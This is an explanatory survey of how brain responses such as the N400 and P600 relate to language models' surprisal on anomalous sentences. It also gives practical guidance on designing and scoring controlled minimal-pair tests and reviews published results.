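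The last of these design choices ensures that differences in the nouns' frequency or length can't explain the results. When thirty students read the scenarios, "snowman" produced the smallest N400, "towel" the largest, and "jacket" one in between. The students' brains responded less strongly to "jacket" than to "towel," even though the children could build neither.

Metusalem and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of events: reading about a snow day brings to mind the things that go with it, whether or not the sentence has a place for them. The obvious alternative explanation is ordinary word association. The researchers had checked that people hardly ever said words like "jacket" in response to words like "snowman". But the related anomalies scored higher, at 0.268 against 0.220, on a computer-based measure of association between each critical word and its whole context. The journal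 version, *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Sentence Comprehension* (2012), found the reduced N400 even when controlling for such associations. The reduction disappeared in a second experiment that left out the opening sentences, so it seems to depend on the described event. The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that this kind of knowledge is itself a rich form of association.

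### When the meal does the devouring

Grammatical errors usually produce a different response, the P600, a positive shift that begins about 500 or 600 milliseconds after the word. In examples from *Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies*, "The cat will bake the food" should produce an N400 effect and "The cat will eating the food" a P600. Results from sentences with reversed roles later contradicted the early impression that the brain keeps errors of meaning and errors of grammar separate.

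Kim and Osterhout had 24 students read sentence beginnings such as "The hearty meal was devouring" and the controls "The hearty meal was devoured" and "The hungry boy was devouring". The first is grammatical, with the same structure as "The hungry boy was devouring", but meals don't devour things, so "devouring" should have produced an N400 effect. It produced a P600 instead. "The dusty tabletop was devouring", which is equally impossible, did produce an N400 effect.

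Other researchers found similar results. Dutch readers showed a P600 and no increase in the N400 at the verb in a sentence meaning "the javelin threw the athletes", according to *A Neurocomputational Model of the N400 and the P600 in Language Processing* (2016). A Dutch sentence about a fox that hunted the poachers also produced a P600.

According to Kim and Osterhout, a meal is so obviously something to devour that readers combine the two words in the sensible way, regardless of the grammar. "Devouring" then looks like a mistake for "devoured", and the brain responds as it does to other grammatical errors. A tabletop is unlikely either to eat or to be eaten, so readers have no sensible way to combine it with "devour". The fox and the poachers are harder to explain this way, because no change to the ending of "hunted" would fix the sentence. They fit better with a looser version of the idea,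 in which the P600 appears whenever a plausible quick reading conflicts with the sentence's actual meaning and the reader has to check.

Li and Futrell (2024) develop this looser version in *Decomposition of surprisal*. They propose that readers first form a shallow representation, which may correct the input, and then a more exact one. In their account, the N400 reflects the effort of forming the first representation, and the P600 reflects the remaining distance between the two. In one of their examples, a storyteller turns an incident into "an amusing antidote". Readers can easily take "antidote" for "anecdote", and it produces a reduced N400 effect together with a P600 effect. "Hearse" in the same position has no such correction and produces only an N400 effect.

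Another possible explanation is that the N400 reflects only how easily the reader retrieves a word's meaning. "Meal" makes the meaning of "devouring" easier to retrieve, whether the meal is devouring or being devoured, while "tabletop" doesn't. The P600 then reflects the difficulty of fitting the word into the sentence. On this account, readers never think, even briefly, that the sentence makes sense.

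Experiments by Chow and colleagues, which Li and Futrell include in their data, narrow down what kind of help the earlier words give. Readers showed a P600 at "served" when a sentence was about which waitress the customer had served. The reversal of roles did not affect the N400. But the N400 at "evicted" did differ between these two sentences:

- "The exterminator inquired which neighbor the landlord had evicted."
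- "The neighbor inquired which exterminator the landlord had evicted."

Both contain the same words, so readers cannot have been responding to the words as an unordered collection. A natural interpretation is that the early response depends on which nouns go with the verb, and that readers take longer to use information about who did what to whom. Chow and colleagues concluded that predictions at this stage rest on associations between words. Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015) argue instead that the predictions come from structured knowledge of events, which includes typical roles, such as the person who serves.

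### Access and integration

The disagreement about reversed roles is part of a longer-running disagreement about what the N400 reflects. *A cortical network for semantics* notes that researchers have reached no consensus, and tries to make progress by locating the source of the response in the brain. On an access account, the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and context makes it smaller by activating some of that meaning in advance. On an integration account, it reflects the effort of combining the word's meaning with that of everything before it.

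The results for "jacket" and "devouring" seem to support the access account, because the context makes these words easier to process even though they fit the sentence very badly. Defenders of integration can answer that a jacket is at least easier to place in a snowy garden than a towel is, and that a reader who has already assumed the meal is what gets eaten will have no trouble with "devouring". The results for the trains and the peanut seem to support integration, because the response depends on what is true of Dutch trains or of this particular peanut. Defenders of access can reply that what people know about the trains, or have just heard about the peanut, could activate "yellow" or "in love" before the word appears.

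Since each account can explain most of the evidence for the other, some researchers prefer a hybrid of the two. Which account is right affects how to interpret a comparison with language models. If the N400 reflects only access, a model whose probabilities match it has matched how well context prepares people for a word, but not necessarily how they understand the sentence.

### Moses and the ark

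Readers' final judgement of a sentence can differ from their brain response at 400 milliseconds. After each sentence, Kim and Osterhout asked participants whether it was a normal sentence of English. Participants accepted only 2% of sentences like the one about the meal, compared with 91% of the well-formed ones. But they knew they had to judge the sentences. In experiments by Fernanda Ferreira that Kim and Osterhout discuss, participants had to name who did something or who had it done to them. After "The cheese ate the mouse", they tended to give the answer that would have been right for "The mouse ate the cheese".

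In the best-known failure of this kind, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this Moses illusion in 1981. Their participants read the questions aloud, so they had not skipped the name, and they knew that some questions might contain an error. The illusion depends on the similarity between Moses and Noah, who are both Old Testament figures with a connection to water and a message from God. People notice the error at once if "Nixon" replaces "Moses".

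Anyone who answers "two" has accepted a false presupposition. People make this mistake because they do not check every word against what they know, and they often miss a wrong word that roughly suits the topic. The mistake does not come from a lack of knowledge or a poor grasp of English.

People's early brain responses also reflect such associations, so a language model's reliance on them is not safe evidence that it lacks understanding, as some researchers take it to be. These responses resemble those of a model that assigns "jacket" a higher probability than "towel" after "building a", or lowers the probability only slightly when a meal devours something. It would be fairer to compare a model's word-by-word probabilities with early responses such as the N400, and its considered answers with the judgements people make when they have time and a reason to look for errors. The pattern of mistakes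 is also more informative than their number. A chatbot that answers "two" to the question about Moses makes a mistake that is common among people, but one that also answers "two" when the question is about Nixon misses an error that people catch.

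## Writing test sentences that surface cues cannot solve

A surface cue is any feature that tends to accompany the right answer without making it right. A language model may favour a word merely because it belongs to the scene, like the readers of the snow-day story, who responded less strongly to "jacket" than to "towel". It can also use cues that would hardly occur to a person taking the test, such as which sentence contains the more common word. Such cues are easier to remove while writing the sentences than to correct for statistically afterwards.

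### Building an item

The following item, invented for illustration, is meant to test whether a model has learned that a joke can amuse only something with feelings.

The researcher starts with a frame, "The comedian's joke amused the ...", and leaves a gap at the end for the critical word. Every version is identical up to that word, so only the word and the full stop after it can make a difference. Without the full stop, "The comedian's joke amused the stage" could be the start of a sensible sentence about the stage crew. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) partly deals with this problem by ending all its test sentences with a full stop.

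The next step is to choose the critical words. Michaelov and colleagues took English sentences from an earlier study of human readers, with five critical words for each frame. The table shows one of their frames next to the invented one. "Impossible" here means that the word violates animacy.

| Event | Is the word related to the frame? | "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." | "The comedian's joke amused the ..." |
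|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and typical | Yes | doctor | audience |
| Possible but atypical | Yes | patient | actor |
| Possible but atypical | No | guest | farmer |
| Impossible | Yes | medication | script |
| Impossible | No | stamp | ladder |

"Theatre" would not work in the fourth row because a joke can amuse the theatre, meaning the people in it, so the sentence would make sense. "Script" works because it has no such reading.

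The researcher can then match or cross each surface cue. Matching makes the cue equal across conditions, so that it doesn't help. Crossing includes every combination, so that the cue favours the wrong answer in some pairs and the right answer in others.

### Frequency, length, relatedness and typicality

Suppose the impossible words were "lectern" and "trowel". A model that had learned only how often each word occurs would prefer "farmer" to both and would pass. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) measures frequency on the Zipf scale, where one point is a tenfold difference and a score of 3 is about one occurrence per million words. For a model that only counts words, a one-point difference in frequency changes surprisal by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The researcher should look up the exact form used in the sentence, because "walks" and "walked" have different frequencies. Michaelov and colleagues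 found that their models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common, even after accounting for relatedness and typicality.

White and Arase tested the effect of word frequency by making versions of BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words. BLiMP is a widely used collection of minimal pairs, generated by a program from templates, that mostly tests grammar. Rare words made the sentences much less probable, but the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the very rare versions. Word frequency therefore matters mainly when it differs between the two sentences in a pair.

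Very rare words are still a poor choice for anomaly tests. The models lost the most accuracy when the answer depended on knowing something about a particular word, such as whether a noun is animate. Three native speakers also had trouble when they checked some of the templates on which the models' accuracy had dropped. They answered "cannot decide" for 32.5% of the pairs with very rare words, compared with 15.6% for common words.

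Length in tokens is harder to notice, because two words of equal length on the page may have different numbers of tokens. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured how including a word or fragment in a model's vocabulary as a single token affects the probability the model gives it. The usual methods build the vocabulary by ranking candidate tokens and cutting off the list at a fixed size. Candidates just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise similar, so any jump in probability there comes from the tokenisation. In models with 850 million parameters, a string that was one token received about 2.7 times the probability it would have had as two. If the possible words in a test were single tokens and the impossible ones were not, a model could pass on this advantage alone. Models divide words differently, so the researcher has to count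 tokens separately for each model.

A model can use semantic relatedness to prefer "actor" to "ladder", because actors and comedians appear in the same texts. One remedy is to use words that are equally related to the context. In an older set of sentences by Glenberg and Robertson, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with leaves or with water. Only the leaves would make a usable pillow, but both words are about equally related to the story. Michaelov and colleagues object that matching also removes the cases in which relatedness would mislead a model, so the results may make the model look more reliable than it is. They instead vary relatedness and possibility independently, as in the table. The hardest test is whether a model prefers "farmer" to "script", because "script" is more closely related to the context but impossible.

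The remaining cue is typicality. If "audience" were the only possible continuation in the test, a model could succeed by learning who usually laughs at jokes, without learning what a joke can or cannot amuse. According to Michaelov and colleagues, most earlier tests of impossible events had this weakness, because the best continuation was always a typical one. Using atypical words such as "farmer" removes much of this advantage, but a farmer is still a more typical target for a joke than a script. The researcher should therefore collect plausibility ratings and include them in the analysis.

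Kauf and colleagues swap the participants in a sentence, such as the teacher and the laptop, so that both versions contain the same words. The test writer still has to control for typicality and word order.

### Crossing contexts with targets

It is rarely possible to match two words on everything, and a model may have preferences that nobody thought to measure. Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge*, use a design that cancels many such preferences without identifying them. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target is right in only one of the contexts. The items cover several areas of basic knowledge, from social interactions to spatial relations. An invented item in the same form could be:

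- Context A: "The lamp is in front of Mina. Mina turns left."
- Context B: "The lamp is in front of Mina. Mina turns right."
- Target 1, which fits context A: "The lamp is to the right of Mina."
- Target 2, which fits context B: "The lamp is to the left of Mina."

The researcher compares each target's probability after the two contexts. The model should assign target 1 a lower surprisal after context A, and target 2 a lower surprisal after context B. The surprisals below, in bits, are also invented. The first model doesn't connect the targets with the contexts. Its surprisal is 3 bits lower for a target with "left" than for one with "right", and 1 bit lower for any target after context A than after context B.

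| | Target 1 after A | Target 1 after B | Target 2 after A | Target 2 after B | Comparisons passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with general preferences only | 18 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 1 of 2 |
| Model that also uses the turn | 14 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 2 of 2 |

The reason is simple algebra. The surprisal of a target T after a context C can be written as a sum of three parts:

surprisal(T after C) = t(T) + c(C) + f(T, C)

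Here t is the effect of the target in any context, c is the effect of the context on any target, and f is everything that depends on the particular combination. Each comparison uses the same target twice, so t cancels. The difference in c helps the model in one comparison and hurts it by the same amount in the other. If f is zero, the model therefore gets one comparison right and one wrong, or ties on both. It can pass both only if f favours the right combinations.

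However, f also includes ordinary association between words. If the contexts were about hugging Ben and hitting Ben, and the targets were "Ben smiled" and "Ben cried", a model could pass both comparisons because "hugging" is associated with "smiled" and "hitting" with "cried". A crossed design also needs a check on relatedness, such as a baseline that scores the combinations by word association alone. In the lamp item, association would lead to wrong answers, since a model that assigns a higher probability to "left" after "left" fails both comparisons.

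The comedian item can use the same design. After "The comedian's assistant printed the ...", "script" is right and "farmer" is wrong. The researcher can check whether each noun has a lower surprisal in the frame where it belongs. The two frames contain different words, so the comparison should include only the surprisals of the critical word and the full stop.

### Asking people about the sentences

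A researcher who has written an anomalous sentence is badly placed to judge whether it is anomalous. Olsen and Padó tested this with 200 sentences, 40 from each of five published datasets whose sentences were supposed to be odd or senseless:

- ADEPT, in which an added adjective is supposed to make a statement impossible, as in "Dead ice is melted".
- The two parts of BLiMP that violate animacy, as in "Every pie knows Eva".
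- PAP, a set of implausible combinations of subject, verb and object, as in "The moon revolves the album".
- CConS, which reverses the usual sizes of things, as in "A chicken lived in a bird's beak".
- Cusp, which consists of altered metaphors, as in "The date was a bus".

For each sentence, two small chat models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote a context in which it might make sense. Sixteen crowdworkers then rated how much sense the sentences made, from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), first without context and then with one of the contexts. Each sentence received four pairs of ratings.

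Only 45.5% of the sentences counted as purely nonsensical when people read them alone, and this fell to 24.5% once a model had supplied a context. The mean rating rose from 3.87 to 5.33 with Phi's contexts and from 3.85 to 5.38 with Llama's. Olsen and Padó define pure nonsense as sentences that allow no interpretation, but they don't state which ratings counted as purely nonsensical. The category must include more than the lowest rating, because people gave that rating only 56 times after reading a context, or about 7% of the time.

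Ratings differed between the datasets. Both raters gave the top score to 36% of the ADEPT sentences, including "An entangled mammal plays". The ratings for BLiMP's animacy violations were closest to those expected for nonsense, with 1, the lowest score, the most common. Both raters also gave 1 to "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", but its rating rose to 6 when Phi described a world where storms bring objects to life, and also when Llama described lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run. Neither model produced a context in which "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall" made sense.

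Some of this increase probably comes from the procedure, because the same person rated a sentence, read a text written to justify it, and rated it again. Olsen and Padó also suggest that switching between the two tasks may have led people to imagine contexts even for sentences they saw alone. The two chat models, which judged each sentence separately, rated the sentences much less sensible than people did. Llama's most common score was 1 and Phi's was 2.

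Agreement between the raters was low. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two people rank the same items, was 0.164 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Ignoring ties, two raters agreed about which of two sentences made more sense only about 58% of the time. The averages over 200 sentences are still informative, but two ratings give little information about any single sentence. If ratings of one sentence typically vary by 2 points, the mean of two ratings is off by about 1.4 points, and the mean of 20 by about 0.4.

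Researchers should therefore not trust a published dataset's "impossible" or "nonsensical" labels without having a fair number of people rate every item and dropping those the raters find acceptable. In the templates that White and Arase chose because models did worse with rare words, accuracy on a yes-or-no question about grammar fell by 6.7 points between common and very rare words. When they kept only pairs on which at least two of three people had chosen the intended answer, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, so faulty items had produced more than a third of the original drop.

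Raters should also say what they think a sentence means, because a high score doesn't show whether they read it literally. In the 400 contexts that Olsen and Padó collected, the sentence was figurative in 55 and part of a fantasy in 78. The researcher can replace a sentence that has a familiar figurative reading. Almost anything can happen in a fantasy, so it is better to prevent fantasy readings by specifying the ordinary world in the instructions, if the test has any.

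### Templates and published items

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of sentences, but the same words recur often. In the original BLiMP, 20 words and their inflected forms fill 14.3% of the noun, verb and adjective slots, according to White and Arase. In their own versions, which use a much larger vocabulary, this share is below 5%.

Repetition is a particular problem for nouns that cause the violation. If "pies" and "muffins" appear only in anomalous sentences, a classifier trained on some of the sentences can learn to reject any sentence containing those words. A model that isn't trained on the test sentences can't learn to do this, but any peculiarity in how it treats "muffin" will affect many pairs. Every noun that causes a violation should also appear in sensible sentences, as "script" does after "printed".

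Another risk is that a model has already seen the test items. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could accurately recall the questions and apply the scoring rules. Example sentences from linguistics may be just as familiar, and Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" surely is. Familiarity can also lower a model's score if it makes an anomalous sentence more probable than its sensible counterpart.

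One way to test for memorization is to drop the examples printed in research articles, since these are the most likely to be in the training data. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) ran this check on invented words that sound round or spiky, such as "maluma" and "takete". ChatGPT identified "maluma" as an English word in 8 of 20 trials, which suggests that the word was in its training data. But with the six best-known examples removed, it still judged 80% of round-sounding words to be round, compared with 58% of spiky-sounding ones, so memory of those examples can't explain the difference.

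Searching the training data for matching runs of tokens is more direct. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) used this method on texts from reading studies, but notes that it misses slightly reworded copies and that the real training data may differ from the public imitation researchers can search. New sentences are the safest choice, and Ivanova and colleagues make them easy to produce by letting the people, objects and places in their templates vary. They also took precautions when releasing their items to keep them out of later training data.

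### How many pairs

All this care leaves many researchers with small sets. Michaelov and colleagues had 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from all the items somebody could have written. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

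At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points for 57 pairs and 4.0 for 154. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 13 points and 8 points. A model that scores 60% on 57 pairs could therefore easily be performing at chance. Halving the standard error requires four times as many pairs, and an interval of 3 points in each direction requires about 1,070.

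Pairs from the same template are not independent, because a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. If 1,000 pairs come from 50 templates, the formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. But if a model gets either all or none of each template's pairs right, there are effectively only 50 observations, and the true standard error is 7.1 points. Real tests fall between these extremes. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how similar the scores within each group are. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations from a table of items.

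### Checklist

- Decide which kind of anomaly to test, and give every anomalous sentence a valid twin. Tests with flawed maths problems need the same control.
- Put the critical word at the end of a fixed frame, and include the full stop in the score.
- Match the frequency of the critical words in the exact form used, and avoid words that people may not know.
- Count tokens with each model's own tokeniser.
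- Cross relatedness with possibility, so that the related word is sometimes the wrong one.
- Include possible events that are atypical.
- Where the material allows it, use two contexts and two targets, and run a baseline that knows only word associations.
- Use each violating noun in sensible sentences too.
- Have people rate every item and explain what they think it means, then remove items with a sensible reading.
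- Write new sentences, or repeat the analysis without the published examples.
- Before running the test, work out the standard error, counting related items as a group.

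## Comparing the probabilities a model gives to normal and anomalous sentences

Once researchers have fair sentence pairs, they compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the two sentences in each pair. This requires access to the probabilities, so researchers mostly run such tests on models they can download.

### Scoring a pair

A model gets a pair right if the sensible sentence has the lower total surprisal, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. In the following pair from Michaelov and colleagues, an explorer could conceivably issue a parking ticket, but a brake could not. The surprisals are invented.

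| | "... by the explorer." | "... by the brake." |
|---|---|---|
| The car was given a parking ticket by the | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Critical word | 18 bits | 14 bits |
| Full stop | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Total | 60 bits | 58 bits |

The shared words contribute equally and cancel out. "Brake" has a lower surprisal than "explorer" in this example because it is associated with cars. The full stop after "brake" has a higher surprisal, since "brake" could be the start of "brake mechanic", but not by enough to offset this. The impossible sentence is therefore four times as probable, a gap of 2 bits, and the pair counts as an error. A gap of 20 bits would also count as one error, so accuracy measures how often a model ranks the sentences correctly but not how large the differences are.

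BERT and similar models need a different score because they fill gaps using the words on both sides instead of predicting from left to right. Kauf and colleagues hide each token in turn, record its log-probability given the rest of the sentence, and add up these values. If a word has several tokens, they also hide the ones that come later in the word, which would otherwise make the hidden token easier to predict. The total isn't a true probability of the sentence, but researchers can compare the totals for the two sentences in a pair in the same way.

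### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf and colleagues tested five base models released between 2018 and 2023. They used 1,215 sentence pairs, counting the active and passive versions of their main set separately. The table shows accuracy on the active version of that set, where the two participants swap places between the sentences in each pair. The last four rows are for simpler models of word statistics.

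| Scorer | Impossible when swapped (the laptop bought the teacher) | Unlikely when swapped (the boy tutored the nanny) |
|---|---|---|
| Average human ratings | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| Structured Distributional Model | 90% | about 49% |
| TinyLSTM | 80% | about 50% |
| Thematic fit | 73% | 62% |
| Verb-noun association | 66% | about 56% |

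All five language models scored almost perfectly on impossible events and noticeably worse on unlikely ones. Part of this gap comes from the sentences themselves, since people's ratings of the two versions differed by an average of 0.38 for unlikely pairs and 0.78 for impossible pairs, where 1 is the largest possible difference. Even so, people's ratings put 95% of the unlikely pairs in the right order. They also put all the impossible pairs in the right order, but Kauf and colleagues had made a perfect score more likely by excluding participants whose ratings of those items differed by less than one point on a seven-point scale.

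The simpler models help to explain where the gap comes from. The verb-noun association model measures how much more often than chance a noun appears as the subject or object of a verb:

association = max(0, log [P(verb, noun) ÷ (P(verb) × P(noun))])

The word-association model counts subjects and objects separately, so "cop" can be strongly associated with "arrest" as its subject and weakly as its object. A sentence's score is the subject's association with the verb plus the object's. The thematic fit model compares the object with an average of the nouns that typically appear in that role. The Structured Distributional Model does this for both the subject and the object, using a large record of which words occur together in which roles. TinyLSTM is a small neural network trained to predict words on only a million words of text.

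All four models did better on impossible events than on unlikely ones, although the difference was statistically significant only for TinyLSTM and the Structured Distributional Model. The gap is therefore not unique to large language models. Text contains many sentences in which people buy things and very few in which things buy people, so even a crude summary of who does what is enough to mark the laptop as an unlikely buyer. Boys and nannies are both people, so it is much harder to work out from such a summary which of them usually tutors the other.

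This weakens the near-ceiling result as evidence of understanding. If a table of typical subjects and objects can reach 90%, a language model that scores 97% may have learned little more than a better version of the table. The scores of 74% to 84% on unlikely events are more informative, because only the thematic fit model scored above chance there. Larger models also did steadily better on these pairs, although the largest, MPT with 30 billion parameters, still scored well below people.

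Hu, Sosa and Ullman gave GPT-2 and Llama 3 models the same phrases about chilling drinks that their human participants had sorted into four categories, from probable to inconceivable. The models' probabilities separated all four categories and broadly matched people's ratings of how likely the events were. A baseline without a neural network failed to separate the categories, so separating them requires more than the statistics in that baseline.

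During training, models separated inconceivable events from impossible ones before they separated impossible events from improbable ones, probably because "chilling a drink using yesterday" breaks a very general pattern. Almost any text contains evidence that physical objects follow "using" more readily than days do. To separate "fire" from "snow", a model needs information about what each does to a drink. But the four endings are different words, so this comparison is more likely to reflect differences in frequency and association than one that swaps the participants.

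### When the topic favours the wrong word

Michaelov and colleagues paired the five endings of sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." in different ways, so that relatedness could help the model, hurt it or make no difference.

They tested base models from ten families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Their text mentions 35 models, but their English results list 40, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They also tested 25 of these, all trained on Mandarin, on a Mandarin version in which the verb changed, so that a student solved, hung, baffled or restrained a maths problem. "Hung" is odd but possible, while "baffled" is related to maths problems but impossible, because a problem can't be confused. The table gives the mean of the published scores, with the range across models in brackets.

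| Possible word | Impossible word | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, related (doctor) | Unrelated (stamp) | 99% (95.5–100) | 92% (77.6–98.3) |
| Typical, related (doctor) | Related (medication) | 93% (85.8–98.1) | 81% (65.5–89.7) |
| Atypical, related (patient) | Unrelated (stamp) | 95% (87.1–98.7) | No such pairs |
| Atypical, related (patient) | Related (medication) | 75% (69.0–79.4) | No such pairs |
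| Atypical, unrelated (guest) | Unrelated (stamp) | 78% (68.4–84.5) | 55% (46.6–69.0) |
| Atypical, unrelated (guest) | Related (medication) | 32% (16.8–42.6) | 34% (22.4–50.0) |

No model scored above 50% when the possible word was unrelated and the impossible one was related. On average, the English models gave the higher probability to the impossible sentence in about two thirds of these pairs. A model that guessed on the 154 English pairs would usually score between 42% and 58%. Only one of the 40 English models scored in that range, and the rest scored too low to be explained by chance. The Mandarin set has only 57 pairs, so the range for guessing is wider, but 20 of the 25 models still scored below it.

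However, possibility also affected accuracy. When both English words were related to the context, or both unrelated, accuracy was about 75% to 78%. Log-odds make these results easier to compare. They are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and are zero at 50%. They are about 1.2 when the words are equally related, about 3 when only the possible word is related and about −0.7 when only the impossible word is. Relatedness thus shifts the log-odds by almost 2 in either direction, more than the roughly 1.2 that possibility contributes by itself. In Mandarin, accuracy with two unrelated words was barely above chance, so the evidence that those models use possibility is weaker when typicality cannot help them.

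These calculations ignore other differences between the words. Michaelov and colleagues accounted for those with a regression on the English pairs, which can be written as follows:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R₊ − b₂R₋ + b₃T₊ − b₄T₋ + b₅F₊ − b₆F₋

Here p is the probability that a model gets a pair right, R is relatedness, T is typicality according to human plausibility ratings, and F is word frequency. A plus sign marks the possible word and a minus sign the impossible one. The regression also allowed for differences between models and between sentences.

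All six effects were statistically significant and in the expected direction. For example, a model did better when the possible word was more related or more typical, and worse when the impossible word was more related or more typical. The two frequency measures improved the fit most, with chi-squared values of 394 and 303, compared with 127 to 198 for the other four. So relatedness has an effect separate from frequency, but frequency probably accounts for some of the raw differences in the table.

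An earlier study by Jones and colleagues, which Michaelov and colleagues describe, fits this explanation. It used the story about Marissa's pillow, in which the possible filling, leaves, and the impossible one, water, are matched for relatedness. GPT-3 gave "leaves" the higher probability on average, but BERT and RoBERTa did not do so consistently.

### Larger models and longer training

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether larger models avoid the problem. They used models from the Pythia family in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each at 20 stages of training.

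Training improved performance on every comparison except the hardest. The accuracy of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters rose from 44.5% before training to 92.9% by the end on pairs like "doctor" and "medication", but fell from 46.5% to 28.4% on pairs like "guest" and "medication". A model has to learn that medication goes with cures before that association can cause errors, so one would expect a fall if the model learns associations faster than it learns which events are possible.

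Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the problem may get worse as models train on more data, but the results only partly support this. Among the fully trained Pythia models, the smallest scored 29.7% on these pairs, almost the same as the model with 6.9 billion parameters. The smaller BLOOM models did better than the larger ones, but Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters did slightly better than its 500-million-parameter version. Scale doesn't seem to solve the problem in these families, but it doesn't reliably make it worse.

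All the impossible sentences in this study violate animacy, so it doesn't test whether topic would also make a model favour "fire" for chilling a drink. The sets are small, and there are no published plausibility ratings for the Mandarin sentences. Michaelov and colleagues excluded chat models because they wanted to measure prediction rather than question answering. Low accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information, since its internal states can distinguish sentences that its probabilities don't.

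### Why a probable sentence need not be plausible

These failures are less strange given that a language model's probabilities estimate what people write, which depends on much more than what can happen. People blink thousands of times a day, for example, but hardly ever mention it. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* calls this mismatch reporting bias. It cites a 2003 study by Keller and Lapata, in which probabilities from a large collection of web text correlated at 0.6 with human plausibility judgements for common word pairs. Text counts are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to plausibility.

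Two sentences can describe equally ordinary events but differ in probability because one uses a rarer word. Hu and colleagues, in their work on grammaticality, compare "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". The second event is no less plausible, but a good model should give the sentence a lower probability because few people are named Cordelia.

Style has a similar effect. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" describe nearly the same event in different words. Kauf and colleagues found that a model's scores were consistent between active and passive versions of a sentence, but less consistent between synonymous sentences like these. If the scores measured only the plausibility of events, changing the vocabulary should have made little difference.

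Michaelov and colleagues tested their models on sentences where relying on topic leads to errors. Relying on topic usually helps, because the next word in a text about medicine is more likely to be "medication" than "stamp". A model that does so will predict ordinary text well and make its worst errors on sentences that hardly anyone writes. Pairs of sentences that swap the participants, such as the teacher and the laptop, are largely free of all three influences.

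### Grammatical errors

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether a low probability can identify what is wrong with a sentence. By "impossible" they mean ungrammatical, not physically impossible. They began with 50 ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and made four alternatives to each:

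- "Cold beer", which is normal but less frequent.
- "Water cold", which is ungrammatical.
- "Cold tears", which is strange, though a person could drink tears.
- "Cold laptops", which is senseless because nobody can drink a laptop.

The senseless version raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical version in all eight models, by 2.3 to 4.7 units on average, although the researchers had expected the ungrammatical version to raise it most. "Cold tears" and similar phrases had about the same effect as the grammatical errors in seven models, and a larger effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The distributions overlapped heavily, so nobody could tell from a sentence's surprisal alone which kind of fault it had.

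The formal account by Hu and colleagues helps to explain this result. Suppose that writers make an error with a small probability ε, and that K different errors are equally likely. A sentence with one error then differs from its correct version by a fixed amount, whatever the message:

difference in surprisal = log₂(K ÷ ε)

If both sentences are grammatical but convey different messages, the difference depends on how often people express each message:

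difference in surprisal = log₂(P(m₁) ÷ P(m₂))

If we assume, for illustration, that there are 1,000 possible errors and that one sentence in 100 contains an error, a grammatical error adds about 16.6 bits of surprisal. A message a million times rarer than the original adds about 19.9. The account therefore allows a sentence with a grammatical error to be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rare message. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon.

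Leivada and colleagues conclude that probabilities are not a reliable proxy for grammaticality. This is a convincing objection to inferring a sentence's fault from a single score, but a less convincing one to comparing "cold water" with "water cold". Those phrases have the same words and apparently the same message, so little except word order can explain a difference in their scores. "Cold laptops" introduces a new word unrelated to drinking. Leivada and colleagues adjusted for the frequency and length of the final nouns but not for how related they were to the rest of the sentence, so some of the large effect for senseless endings may come from the change of topic.

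### Contradictions between sentences

The same method can test whether a model detects a contradiction between two sentences that are each normal on their own. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) put pairs of statements into the frame "Since ..., therefore ..." and measured the average surprisal of the content words in the second statement. If the average was above a threshold, they classified the pair as a contradiction. They chose the threshold using one set of human-labelled pairs and kept it for all other tests.

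Four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters scored 83% to 100% on statements about capital cities, languages and software, but only about 62% to 64% on everyday sentence pairs that people had labelled, where guessing would give 50%. The high scores are harder to interpret because a model that has learned that Valletta is the capital of Malta can give "Brasília" a low probability without comparing two sentences. When the researchers left out the first statement about a capital city, surprisal still separated true statements from false ones well, though at a higher threshold.

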